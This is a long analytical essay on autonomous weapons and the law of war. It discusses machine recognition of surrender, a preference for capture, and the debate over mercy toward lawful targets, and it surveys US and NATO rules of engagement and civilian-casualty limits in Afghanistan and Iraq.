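A machine designed to capture rather than kill when possible has to recognise surrender. Sparrow argues that this is much harder than finding soldiers. A system might identify an enemy soldier as a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. To recognise surrender, it would have to detect that he had dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands, and the accepted signals vary between countries and types of unit.

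According to Sparrow, someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and to signal this so clearly that ignoring it would be unreasonable. The machine must also allow for perfidy, which here means faking surrender to get the enemy to lower his guard.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law does not require anyone to know a person's private intentions. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise someone laying down a weapon and raising his hands. He cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns recognise several signs of surrender. He is right about the wording, and machine vision has improved greatly since 2015. Recognising the gesture does not show whether the surrender is feigned, but human soldiers often miss feigned surrenders too.

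Sparrow considers three standards for how reliable the machine must be, without choosing among them: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. The first is the most lenient, and a machine's not needing to protect itself is a reason to reject it. A soldier who fires at a half-raised hand can say that he would have died if he had guessed wrong, but someone who sends a machine cannot use that excuse on its behalf.

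The time between launch and strike also matters. By Sparrow's figures, an American Mk 48 torpedo may take as long as forty minutes to reach a target at maximum range. If the target ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked the target. An underwater drone that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is different, because nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered. Sparrow describes the torpedo as on a tight leash and the drone as on a long one. He suspects that using long-leash weapons may breach the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, but is undecided about whether it is wrong.

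Telling a machine to prefer capture makes it more important that the machine can recognize when people have surrendered or become helpless. A machine that calls on people to surrender, or shoots to wound, will often face people who have just done one or the other, and Article 41 protects them from further attack. Rubber bullets do not solve this, because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with those either. The preference is also easy to exploit if soldiers can raise their hands whenever the machine comes near and pick up their rifles when it leaves.

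Sparrow favours confining autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is easy to see or rarely arises. A tank crew that surrenders usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, which a machine could plausibly recognise. Canning proposed, among other things, that the weapons attack only forces that are firing at the time. Sparrow objects that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when a machine was near, which is lawful. He concedes that stopping enemy fire this way would be useful, but the machine could not then attack troops who were moving or digging in.

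### Human control over non-lethal force

Wood would let a machine act alone when it does not aim to kill, and have it ask a person when killing might be necessary. Sparrow had already objected that asking for permission fails when communications are down or there is no time for a person to decide well, and that a weapon that must always ask is no longer autonomous. Wood answers that supervisors can give blanket permission in advance. But a drone with permission to use whatever force it judges appropriate can select people and kill them without further human action, which his argument was meant to rule out.

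His other suggestion, leaving non-lethal force to the machine, also has problems. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, examines sentry robots that their makers advertise for stopping intruders. A US Air Force account describes one, the SCOUT, disabling an intruder with pepper spray after he refused its controller's commands. The maker of another, the Guardium, says the robot can hold suspects back until security forces arrive.

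Brehm assesses these machines under human rights law, which governs policing and still applies in war where IHL does not displace it. Stopping someone to check their identity restricts their freedom of movement. Holding them even very briefly can count as depriving them of liberty, which brings heavier duties for the state. The European Court of Human Rights treats the difference between the two as a matter of degree. The right to life may also apply to force that kills nobody. The legal duties therefore vary greatly with the circumstances, and Brehm concludes that people must exercise essentially the same control over each use whether or not the robot's weapon is labelled "non-lethal".

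In a war between states, a party may intern enemy soldiers as prisoners of war because of their status alone, so in theory a machine could detain them. Brehm expects procedural safeguards to leave little room for this in practice. In other armed conflicts, somebody has to decide each internment individually. This is a difficulty for Wood, who most wants machines to arrest insurgents.

### The weapon's nature or its use

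Wood argues that autonomous weapons are weapons rather than combatants, so he applies Article 35(2)'s ban on superfluous injury to the machine's design. This avoids a difficulty in Goodman's argument, which depends on treating a single decision to fire as a method of warfare. Wood even accepts that the treaties he relies on do not require soldiers to aim at less vital parts of the body.

Schmitt and Thurnher read the article as concerning only a weapon's effect on the person it hits, whether a human or a computer chose the target. On that view, an ordinary rifle round is still lawful when a machine fires it. An autonomous weapon would breach the article if it carried an unlawful munition, such as a bomb designed to leave fragments that surgeons struggle to find.

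Wood could reply that where a machine aims is part of its design. He cites a 1997 ICRC report that proposed treating a weapon as causing superfluous injury if it led to more than 25% mortality in the field or more than 5% in hospital. A machine that hit the head every time would probably exceed the field limit even with ordinary bullets. But those limits were only a proposal, and the aiming point may be a software setting. If an operator can switch it from chest to knee before launch, the choice seems to be part of the weapon's use rather than its design, and Wood then needs the same rule against unnecessary killing as Goodman.

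A rifle shot to the chest does not always kill, so the Saint Petersburg Declaration's objection to weapons that make death inevitable does not fill the gap.

Wood admits that if lethal machines fought better, the principle of necessity would give no reason to forbid them. He therefore relies on the weapons review under Article 36, arguing that states must first show convincingly that lethality brings a military advantage. But the article sets no standard of proof and contains no presumption against lethal weapons. A defence ministry could therefore conclude fairly quickly that lethality brings an advantage, on the grounds that wounded soldiers sometimes shoot back.

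### If the least-harmful-means rule is not law

If Goodman is right, machines would make the law more demanding. Killings are often not manifestly unnecessary because the attackers are in danger. Without that danger, more killings would be unlawful, provided the machine could hold or disable the person. If Corn and colleagues are right, an enemy fighter's status is enough to justify killing him, whether a person or a machine fires the shot. Wood answers them with the 1956 US Army manual, which both sides already cite. His legal conclusion therefore cannot be much firmer than Goodman's, which most states do not act on.

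The moral argument does not depend on the rule. If an army can stop a man without killing him and without endangering anyone else, it needs another reason to kill him. An army could adopt this principle as policy and forbid its machines to choose lethal force. Such a ban would be easier to program than an instruction to use minimum force, which Wood thinks requires moral and legal judgements that machines cannot make. He accepts that a machine unable to reach its supervisor might let civilians or friendly soldiers die, but expects the ban to reduce deaths on average. Commanders may find it hard to accept that risk to their own soldiers.

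Wood's later work is more favorable to lethal machines. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, Wood (2022) defended autonomous weapons as an alternative to war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the rule of distinction applies to attacks rather than weapons, so whether a machine is lawful may depend on where it is used.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone, while a small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, and concludes that the attacker must normally use the drone. He does not consider whether the drone could shoot the soldiers in the legs instead of killing them.

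The two articles do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier one is about needless harm to fighters and the later one about telling lawful targets from protected people, and the drone may be too crude to wound on purpose. But the later article leaves fighters with less protection. It sets aside the debate over their right to life as beyond its scope. It also says that full-time members of armed groups may be attacked at any time, whereas in 2020 Wood wanted states to arrest insurgents they regarded as criminals. And it rejects the ICRC commentary's view that a defenceless enemy is already hors de combat, arguing that an unarmed man can still choose to fight. On that reading, Article 41 would protect the commander in the shower from neither a soldier nor a machine.

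## Sparing a lawful target: the soldier George Orwell did not shoot

Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom neither the law nor their orders protect. George Orwell did so in the Spanish Civil War, while fighting in the militia of the POUM, a small Marxist party. A man, apparently a messenger, jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along its parapet in full view. He was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot who would probably have missed a running man at a hundred yards, but the trousers were part of the reason. He wrote that he had come to Spain to shoot at Fascists, but "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a ...", and he saw the man as a fellow creature like himself.

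The philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), along with others about what he calls naked soldiers, enemies who were bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun when somebody had them in his sights. Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill such men. But he writes that refusing to kill them "seems to go to the heart of the war convention", his name for the norms of fighting, because it treats the enemy's life as worth as much as one's own.

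In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use these stories to argue against autonomous weapons. They hold that a machine could obey IHL perfectly and still take away the freedom to hold back, which matters in war.

### Mercy and the duty to fight

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it does more good than duty requires. The idea comes from Catholic theology. J. O. Urmson revived it in 1958 by arguing that some acts have moral value even though nobody can demand them or blame a person for not doing them. *Battlefield Mercy* (Renic 2019) applies the idea to soldiers who, on humanitarian grounds, spare an enemy they are entitled to kill.

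But soldiers also have a duty to fight. US military law allows the death penalty for soldiers who wilfully fail to do their utmost to engage or destroy enemy troops. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, crept up to an Austrian position at night and was about to shoot a young officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and he let the man live. He later wrote that he had known it was his duty to fire.

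Renic agrees with Frances Kamm that an act can be supererogatory even if it breaks a duty, which some philosophers deny. Kamm imagines a woman who stops at a car crash on her way to lunch and offers the victim a kidney. Nobody would blame her for missing her lunch appointment. But a soldier's duty to the people fighting beside him is much weightier, so Renic praises mercy only towards enemies who pose no immediate physical threat, and considers it unjust to spare one who does. That leaves a fairly narrow group of people who are harmless for the moment but whom the law does not yet protect. The group is narrower still if the ICRC commentary is right that a defenceless enemy is already hors de combat, since sparing him is then a legal duty.

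Besides the target's vulnerability, Renic names empathy and self-reflection as motives for sparing him. Ernst Jünger, a German officer in the same war as Lussu, was about to kill a panicking British officer but spared him when the man held out a photograph of himself with his family. Armies have worked to suppress such empathy. F. P. Crozier, a British brigadier, thought his men too kindly and wrote that he had to "corrode" their mentality. Self-reflection may stop a soldier who feels that a particular killing would destroy something in himself, though Renic offers this only as preliminary speculation.

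In the Gulf War, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks to warn the crews, so that they could escape before the pilots destroyed the tanks. One pilot explained that they wanted to feel at peace with themselves. They gave up unusually little military advantage by sparing the crews, because the Iraqi army lost the tanks anyway.

### What a perfectly lawful machine would take away

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that machines can follow IHL as well as people or better. They still want a person to be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. This is stricter than the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

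They argue that a war can stay smaller than the law would allow, because IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. They fear that autonomous weapons could bring "the full extent of permissible force, all the time, against all legitimate targets". A soldier can also decline to shoot out of pity, on principle or on a whim that nobody can explain. Once a machine has replaced the soldier, they argue, neither the person who launched it nor the person in its path can reasonably believe that things might turn out differently. In their view, that possibility is part of human dignity, which includes the sense that nobody's life story is written in advance.

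The structural argument is overstated. A machine whose target profile covers only radars ignores every other lawful target, and its commander can choose not to use it. The machine does remove the last chance to reconsider after launch, but how much killing that adds depends on how often people would have used the chance. The argument from choice depends less on numbers. But the soldier Orwell spared probably never learned of it, and a soldier under a drone may not know whether it has a pilot. The hope at stake is mostly a general hope that somebody on the other side might relent.

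Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more concerned with the lives themselves. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he warned that if machines use all the force the law allows, people whom a soldier would have spared will die. That worry would fade if machines killed fewer people overall. Shany and Shereshevsky would still regret the loss of choice, although they accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom they also quote, objects that a robot lacks the agency to choose not to shoot and cannot put down its gun out of pity. Shany and Shereshevsky share his concern but do not require restraint to come from pity or any other good motive.

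Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, objects instead that lawful killing can itself be wrong. IHL gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill, so a Russian invader may lawfully shoot a Ukrainian defender who has done nothing to lose his right to life. There are good reasons to give people this permission, since many soldiers act under duress or have been misled about their cause. A robot is never under duress, and Eggert concludes that these reasons do not extend to it. On her view, the defender has a right to his life, so sparing him would not be mercy, and having a human pull the trigger would not make killing him right. Eggert considers the obvious objection that the people who launch the robot may themselves be misled or under duress, but her answer mostly repeats that killing by machine needs its own justification.

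In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins model soldiers as consenting to give up their right not to be targeted, but only when the opponent can reason morally, including about whether to use that permission. This would explain why the possibility of mercy matters even to soldiers who never receive it. However, the model is of volunteers, and many of the soldiers in Walzer's stories were conscripts.

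### Heller's reply

Kevin Jon Heller, who had opposed Goodman over the duty to capture, also rejects the appeal to compassion. Heller (2023) argues that compassion has little place in modern war, because someone dropping bombs from 25,000 feet or firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away cannot see whom he is killing. He adds that compassion does not prevent mistakes, and cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers can feel hatred as well as pity, he notes. He points to a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and thinks soldiers are far more likely to obey an unlawful order than to refuse it. In his view, a machine that never attacked anyone it had identified as a civilian would be an improvement.

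Heller counts drone crews among those too far away to feel compassion, because people appear to them as little more than smudges on a screen. Renic, however, describes a British drone operator who recalled watching one of two suspected ISIS members throw himself on top of the other as the missile came in. The operator took them for father and son, and could not forget it. But the crew did not spare the target in any of the drone strikes Renic describes, so empathy at a distance may trouble the operator without saving anyone.

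Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a human error in close combat. He was leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make the lethal decisions in ground combat, with machines only advising them, but his story supports Heller's position at least as well as his own.

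Most of this is about obeying the law, which Shany and Shereshevsky have already granted that machines might do better. On lawful targets, Heller relies on another of Walzer's cases. At Anzio, in Italy, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day too much to notice he was exposed. They talked it over and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller agrees with the sergeant, arguing that the German had been trained to kill and might have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews. He adds that if many soldiers spared the enemy, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was fighting off an aggressor. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that sparing lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise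 war than to humanise it.

Nobody can know whether the German went on fighting or surrendered a week later without firing another shot. The sergeant had a better argument because he pointed to a definite disadvantage, but the soldiers caused it themselves by scaring the man off. If they had left him alone, they would have given nothing away. Heller accepts some extra restraint. In a footnote to the 2025 article he writes that it is always better to disable a combatant than to kill him, although the law does not require it. He objects to mercy that leaves the enemy able to fight.

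Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that critics of autonomous weapons need not think soldiers are good. They think it matters that a machine is not sensitive to vulnerability, and that programming it beforehand differs from deciding to kill at the moment of killing. Heller asks why either fact should make war more violent. Schwarz and Renic do not answer directly, and may not need to, because a killing can be objectionable even if it does not raise the death toll.

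### How often soldiers hold their fire

To show that mercy is rare, Heller states that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when they are legally entitled to. His footnote cites a book chapter on military robots, but the figure there is for soldiers in Vietnam who shot at the enemy, whether or not they killed anyone.

S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, gave a much lower figure in *Men Against Fire* (1947), claiming that at most about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical battle of the Second World War. Writers still cite this figure as evidence that people are reluctant to kill. But the historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never gathered the data. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no such counts, and an officer who went with him to interviews did not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

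Even a reliable count of how many soldiers fired would not measure mercy. A soldier may hold his fire because he is afraid or has nothing to aim at, and one who has been shooting all morning may still spare an enemy he finds bathing. Orwell gave poor marksmanship as one of his reasons for not shooting. Walzer's cases come from memoirs, and a soldier who shot the bathing man has less reason to write about it. Nobody seems to know how many lives mercy saves, so Heyns's fear that those lives will be lost and Heller's confidence that there are few of them are both largely guesses.

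### Whether anyone has a right to mercy

Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, considers the argument from mercy the only dignity-based objection to autonomous weapons that stands on its own, but too weak to justify a ban. Enemy soldiers, Zając argues, have a right to the treatment that IHL prescribes, including safety once they surrender, but not to anything more, or to any particular feelings in their attacker. This is convincing about rights, but supererogatory acts are by definition ones that nobody has a right to, so a world without them could be worse even if it wronged no one.

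Zając's point about the harm mercy can do is harder to answer. In April 1865, as the Confederates were abandoning Richmond, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw their army escaping across a bridge. He did not have the heart to turn his artillery on them, and expected to capture them soon anyway. His men then had to fight the same troops for another week, while Grant worried that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas. Grant knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his men at risk. A private who spares someone lacks both that knowledge and that authority, and Zając expects such acts to do more harm than good on average when the private's side is in the right.

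He makes an exception for the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides. Sparing individual enemies there could grow into a local truce that saved lives in both trenches. He makes another exception for child soldiers and people forced to fight under threat of death, whom he considers innocent in any war. The American writer Paul Scharre describes how his unit, while watching a village in Afghanistan, came across a child of about six whom the Taliban were using as a spotter. The unit refused even to consider shooting the child, although this put the mission and their own lives at risk.

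### Writing leniency into the software

Zając thinks that an army could give its machines stricter rules of engagement wherever they are likely to meet children or forced recruits, and that the machines could take more risks to capture them. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines which held back in this way would weaken their argument, but see few signs that states plan to build them.

Suppose an army adopted the rule "do not fire on the unarmed and unaware". Orwell's runner was effectively unarmed, since he had both hands on his trousers, but he was sprinting along a parapet in full view and presumably knew that the enemy could see him, so the rule would probably not protect him. Lussu's officer was unaware but very likely armed, so it would probably not protect him either. It would not cover the man with the photograph, who knew what was about to happen, or the Iraqi tank crews once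 the helicopters had warned them. The German at Anzio fits best, if his rifle was out of reach. The rule would also protect people whom few armies would agree to spare, such as a general asleep at headquarters or a battalion asleep in its barracks.

This kind of leniency would also be hard to program. Heller argues that IHL suits machines because it mostly depends on visible behaviour, such as wearing a uniform or raising one's hands, and people are bad at reading each other's minds. A soldier is sometimes visibly unarmed, but being unaware is a state of mind, which the machine would have to infer from posture or gaze. Such leniency is therefore harder to encode than the law itself, though a flat ban on firing at people is not.

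Even with a better list of conditions, a programmer could not anticipate every detail like the cigarette and the photograph, which moved the men who saw them because nobody had planned for them. A rule does, however, work on days when a soldier would have been tired or angry, and it applies equally to an enemy with an unappealing face. If the aim is to save lives, as it was for Heyns, a good rule might well save more than soldiers' moods do. But no rule can keep a person free to choose at the moment of killing, because whoever wrote the rule made the choice earlier, about people they would never see.

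An army could restore some unpredictability by having the machine spare one lawful target in ten at random, so that anyone it targeted could hope to survive. Shany and Shereshevsky value even a soldier's whim, so it is not obvious why they should reject a lottery. The best reason is probably that a soldier who acts on a whim could have acted otherwise and can answer for the choice. A lottery would also spare a sniper taking aim as readily as a man holding up his trousers, because the choice does not depend on anything about the person. Limiting the lottery to harmless people would avoid sparing the sniper, but the army would then have to explain why it still killed nine in ten of them.

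The enemy could exploit the fixed rule much more easily than the lottery, because nobody can qualify for a lottery on purpose. Once its soldiers noticed that the machines did not fire on unarmed men who seemed not to see them, they could send messages and ammunition forward with porters who carried no rifles and never looked up. This would probably be lawful, because Additional Protocol I defines perfidy as betraying an enemy's belief that the law protects someone, and here only the policy of the army using the machines would protect the porters. That army would gain a little, since a porter without a rifle cannot shoot, but it would have to let the ammunition through or change the rule.

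Human mercy is also hard to program into a weapon because it is rare and unpredictable. Heller argues that compassion does an army no harm only while it remains exceptional. When a thousand drones run the same software, sparing a target becomes a policy rather than one soldier's exception, and the harm to the army grows accordingly.

A narrow rule avoids much of this. Zając notes that a machine could often recognise child soldiers by their height, which is much easier to measure than awareness and which adults cannot easily fake. The Taliban could still use more children as spotters if they learned that the machines would not fire on children. But a commander who accepted that risk would have some knowledge of the wider situation and the authority to decide, both of which Zając complains that merciful privates lack.

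## Rules of engagement stricter than the law: US and NATO practice since Afghanistan

Commanders can order restraint through rules of engagement. US and NATO forces have used such orders to forbid many attacks that the law of war would have allowed, most visibly in Afghanistan from 2009.

### How rules of engagement are made

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a textbook on the law of war, gives an early example from Bunker Hill in 1775, where a rebel officer supposedly told his men to hold fire until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. The chapter suggests that modern rules are rarely as clear or brief. A modern set can run to dozens of numbered rules, and most sets are secret. Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) as an unclassified model that any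 country could adapt.

Rules of engagement come from the law of war, government policy and the tactical needs of the mission. The law sets the outer limit, so no policy can authorise an unlawful attack. Within that limit, a government may forbid its forces to do something lawful, for instance because it will accept fewer civilian deaths than the law allows. Tactical needs can also lead to restraint, as when an army forbids its gunners to destroy a bridge it wants to capture intact.

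National authorities approve rules of engagement, or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN approves them with its members' agreement. Commanders further down may tighten the rules but not exceed them, and anyone who finds them too strict has to ask for a change. Some rules take effect only when a named commander activates them. US forces also have standing rules, set out in a 2005 instruction that was still current when military lawyers published the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020).

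In a coalition, each country approves the rules for its own troops, so two units in the same area may have different ones. AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009) reports that when NATO tightened its rules on air strikes that year, Royal Air Force commanders said the change only brought the coalition into line with long-established British procedures.

Rules of engagement for a mission do not normally limit the right to self-defence against an actual or imminent attack. Boddens Hosang (2021), a Dutch defence ministry lawyer, notes in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* that the rules generally include a phrase to this effect. Some countries, however, let commanders restrict even individual self-defence, and the Sanremo handbook has a sample rule for them. The self-defence exception is also broad, because soldiers may fire before the enemy does if they judge that an attack is imminent.

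The handbook's restrictions are short sentences with blanks for the drafter to fill in. Rule 27A prohibits indirect fire, such as artillery or mortars, and the drafter specifies which kinds and in which situations, for example in populated areas. Rule 31A requires visual identification of a target, which may be through binoculars or a periscope. Rule 31B lets the drafter require further evidence from a list that includes thermal imaging and flight path. Commanders must treat any action that isn't in the rules as forbidden, apart from self-defence and ordinary navigation. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a similar guide for drafting national and multinational rules.

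### A legal rule and a stricter order built on it

The proportionality rule permits some civilian deaths, but Cole and colleagues list stricter standards that a commander may impose in exceptional cases. One prohibits attacks in which any civilian harm is foreseeable. Others prohibit attacks expected to kill a specified number of people, or anyone of a specified class, such as children. A commander may also order forces to disable certain objectives rather than destroy them.

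Suppose insurgents are firing a mortar from a farmyard and a family is in the house. Under the law, the commander has to judge whether the likely deaths would be excessive given how much the mortar matters. Under the first of the stricter standards, the family's presence rules out the attack. At step six of the handbook's targeting checklist, the commander asks whether the orders permit any collateral damage. If they don't, the attack stops there, before the legal question about excessive harm at step ten.

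The stricter order is therefore easier to apply than the law, provided the commander knows the family is there. The order would generally not apply if the mortar shells were landing on the commander's own troops, because Cole and colleagues exempt self-defence from these standards.

Boddens Hosang gives the example of an order that forbids artillery to fire unless the unit it supports can see the target and direct the fire. The law does not require this of gunners who have otherwise taken the proper precautions, but an army may want it for political reasons or to reduce civilian harm further.

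### The directive of July 2009

International forces in Afghanistan killed 828 civilians in 2008, 39% of the civilian deaths that year. On 4 May 2009, US aircraft bombed a village in Farah province during a long firefight and killed at least 26 more. *New Directive on Air Strikes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) reported that the military's investigation found the strikes lawful but advised commanders to prioritize avoiding civilian casualties unless they faced a direct or imminent threat. If that finding was right, better compliance with the law would not have prevented the deaths in Farah.

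General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, that June. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that he aimed to limit close air support to cases where coalition or Afghan forces were in imminent danger of being overrun. He issued his tactical directive on 2 July. Most of it stayed secret, but the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reprints the part that ISAF released.

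McChrystal allowed air-to-ground weapons and indirect fire against residential compounds only "under very limited and prescribed conditions", which ISAF did not release. According to an official account, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone 2009), if Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, troops could break contact and wait for them to come out instead of calling for aircraft. Afghan forces were to lead any entry into an Afghan house. ISAF troops could not enter or fire into a mosque or any other religious or historical site except in self-defence.

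Commanders could still protect their soldiers' lives if they had no other effective way to counter a threat. This made the self-defence exception narrower than usual, because a unit that could safely withdraw arguably had another option.

McChrystal's reason for these restrictions was mainly strategic. He believed that the coalition would lose the war if it lost the population's support. He acknowledged that restraint put his troops at risk, but believed that alienating the population would endanger them more. He wrote that he could not prescribe the right amount of force for every situation and that he expected troops to follow his intent.

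### Civilian deaths, coalition losses and insurgent attacks

Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, give the most detailed public account of the results. In the year after the directive, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Because the amount of fighting also changed, they used ISAF's own records to calculate how many civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident. Between January 2009 and January 2010, the rate fell from about one casualty per 25 incidents to one per 50.

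Over the same period, the ratio for insurgents stayed at roughly 0.15, which makes it less likely that the fighting had simply become less dangerous for civilians. But the study compares one force before and after a change, and the improvement began in late May, several weeks before the directive and before McChrystal took command. The outcry over Farah may have made pilots and commanders more careful without any new order. It is reasonable to credit the improvement to general pressure from above, which the directive put in writing, but the data can't show how much the written restrictions added.

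*Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of casualties that ISAF caused, cites a finding that civilian casualties from escalation-of-force incidents, such as shootings at checkpoints, fell by 50% after ISAF's directives. But total civilian deaths rose in the first year because insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro think the restrictions probably contributed to the rise, since limits on firepower protected the Taliban as well as civilians.

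Soldiers complained that the policy put them in greater danger. A US Ranger officer described an incident in which a platoon came under fire from a two-storey compound and one man was seriously wounded. Grenades, machine guns and anti-tank rounds failed to stop the gunmen behind the thick walls. The platoon asked for a Hellfire missile from an Apache helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. A British sergeant in Helmand agreed that the coalition had been killing too many civilians, but complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back". According to RFE/RL, troops were also frustrated that they couldn't bomb buildings where they suspected Taliban were hiding. A British general proposed a medal for "courageous restraint", but the idea never won enough support.

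The figures on coalition losses are less clear than either side suggests. Kolenda (2016) reasoned in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* that if the restrictions led to more soldiers' deaths, the increase should appear in ground fights, where troops were most likely to call for air support. He found that the rate of troop deaths in such fights, adjusted for the size of the force, was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive on civilian casualties. For US troops, the rate fell by 22% between 2010 and 2012, while civilian deaths caused by international forces fell by 41%.

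Losses rose sharply in 2009 and 2010, however, the years of McChrystal's directive and the loudest complaints. Kolenda attributes the rise to newly arrived American units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. That is plausible, but annual averages cannot separate the effect of harder fighting from that of fewer air strikes. A comparison that starts in 2010 also begins near the peak, so some decline was likely anyway. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that restraint caused a lasting rise in deaths, but it doesn't rule out a temporary one in 2009 and 2010.

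Both main accounts also come from people who worked on the policy. Felter led ISAF's counterinsurgency advisory team, and Kolenda drafted McChrystal's counterinsurgency guidance, according to his biography in Kolenda, Reid and Rogers's *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (2016).

McChrystal's strategic argument has some statistical support. In April 2010 the advisory team found that attacks on the coalition increased after ISAF killed civilians and stayed higher for fourteen weeks. Attacks on the coalition also increased when the Taliban killed civilians, but the effect was much smaller. Felter, Shapiro and their colleagues found a shorter effect in Iraq. A typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians led to about two extra attacks in a district over the next two weeks, and to about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province in the following week. These studies concern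 civilian casualties rather than the directive, but they suggest that preventing casualties would help an army, at least in a war where it depends on civilians for information.

### Why Petraeus stopped commanders from adding restrictions

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal as commander of ISAF in July 2010. He reviewed the directive and found it generally sound, but concluded that some lower-ranking officers had been adding their own restrictions. In August he issued a new version that barred subordinates from restricting the guidance further without his approval. ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) quotes part of it.

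Petraeus's rule on air strikes and artillery was stricter on paper than the released part of McChrystal's. Before any strike, the commander approving it had to "determine that no civilians are present". A commander who could not assess the risk of civilians being present had to hold fire, except under two secret conditions concerning danger to ISAF and Afghan forces. Petraeus also called protecting troops and protecting civilians moral imperatives, and told commanders to reinforce the right of self-defence.

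The soldiers were therefore complaining partly about restrictions that officers had added as they passed the order down. Each officer had a reason to add a margin of safety. A Ranger commander, for example, told Felter and Shapiro that his unit feared making the mistake that got the whole task force shut down.

General John Allen's directive of November 2011 told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, again with an exception for self-defence. Additional Protocol I already contains a similar rule, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, although the United States has disputed that presumption.

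### The casualty limit

A casualty limit looks more suitable for software because it is a number. The US military called its limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Planners who expected a strike to kill more civilians than the limit had to seek approval from a higher authority.

Planners first checked whether the target was on a no-strike list and then estimated what a given weapon would do to the buildings around it. If civilians were likely to be in range, they considered a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. If the danger remained, they used the area affected and tables of how many people such a building usually holds by day and by night to estimate deaths, and compared the result with the limit.

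During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned air strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Moseley, the general in charge of the air campaign, later said that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The rule made senior officials review the worst cases, but it apparently did not stop any that reached them.

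Later limits were much lower. In Afghanistan, a planned strike reportedly needed higher approval if planners expected even one civilian death. Against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the limit was zero for a long time, but by 2016 commanders could accept up to ten expected civilian deaths for some targets. The limit depended on the target's importance, so someone still had to judge how important a particular militant was before the limit could be set.

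A casualty limit can also be mistaken for a legal test. Even when the limit is ten, nine expected deaths may be excessive if the target is a single sentry, so the commander still has to apply the proportionality rule. A strike above the limit may be lawful if the target is important enough. By most accounts, the US military dropped the cut-off value from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Israeli forces have used their own casualty limits in Gaza.

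The estimate of how many people are in a house is the weakest part of the calculation. A table of average occupancy at midnight can't show that three other families have taken shelter there. If someone enters two when twenty people are inside, software can compare the numbers correctly and still approve a strike that kills all twenty.

### Near certainty and the preference for capture

In May 2013 President Barack Obama approved a stricter standard for strikes against terrorist suspects outside "areas of active hostilities". At the time, the standard applied in places such as Yemen and Somalia but not in Afghanistan. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any civilians. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local government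 could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. The president could authorise exceptions.

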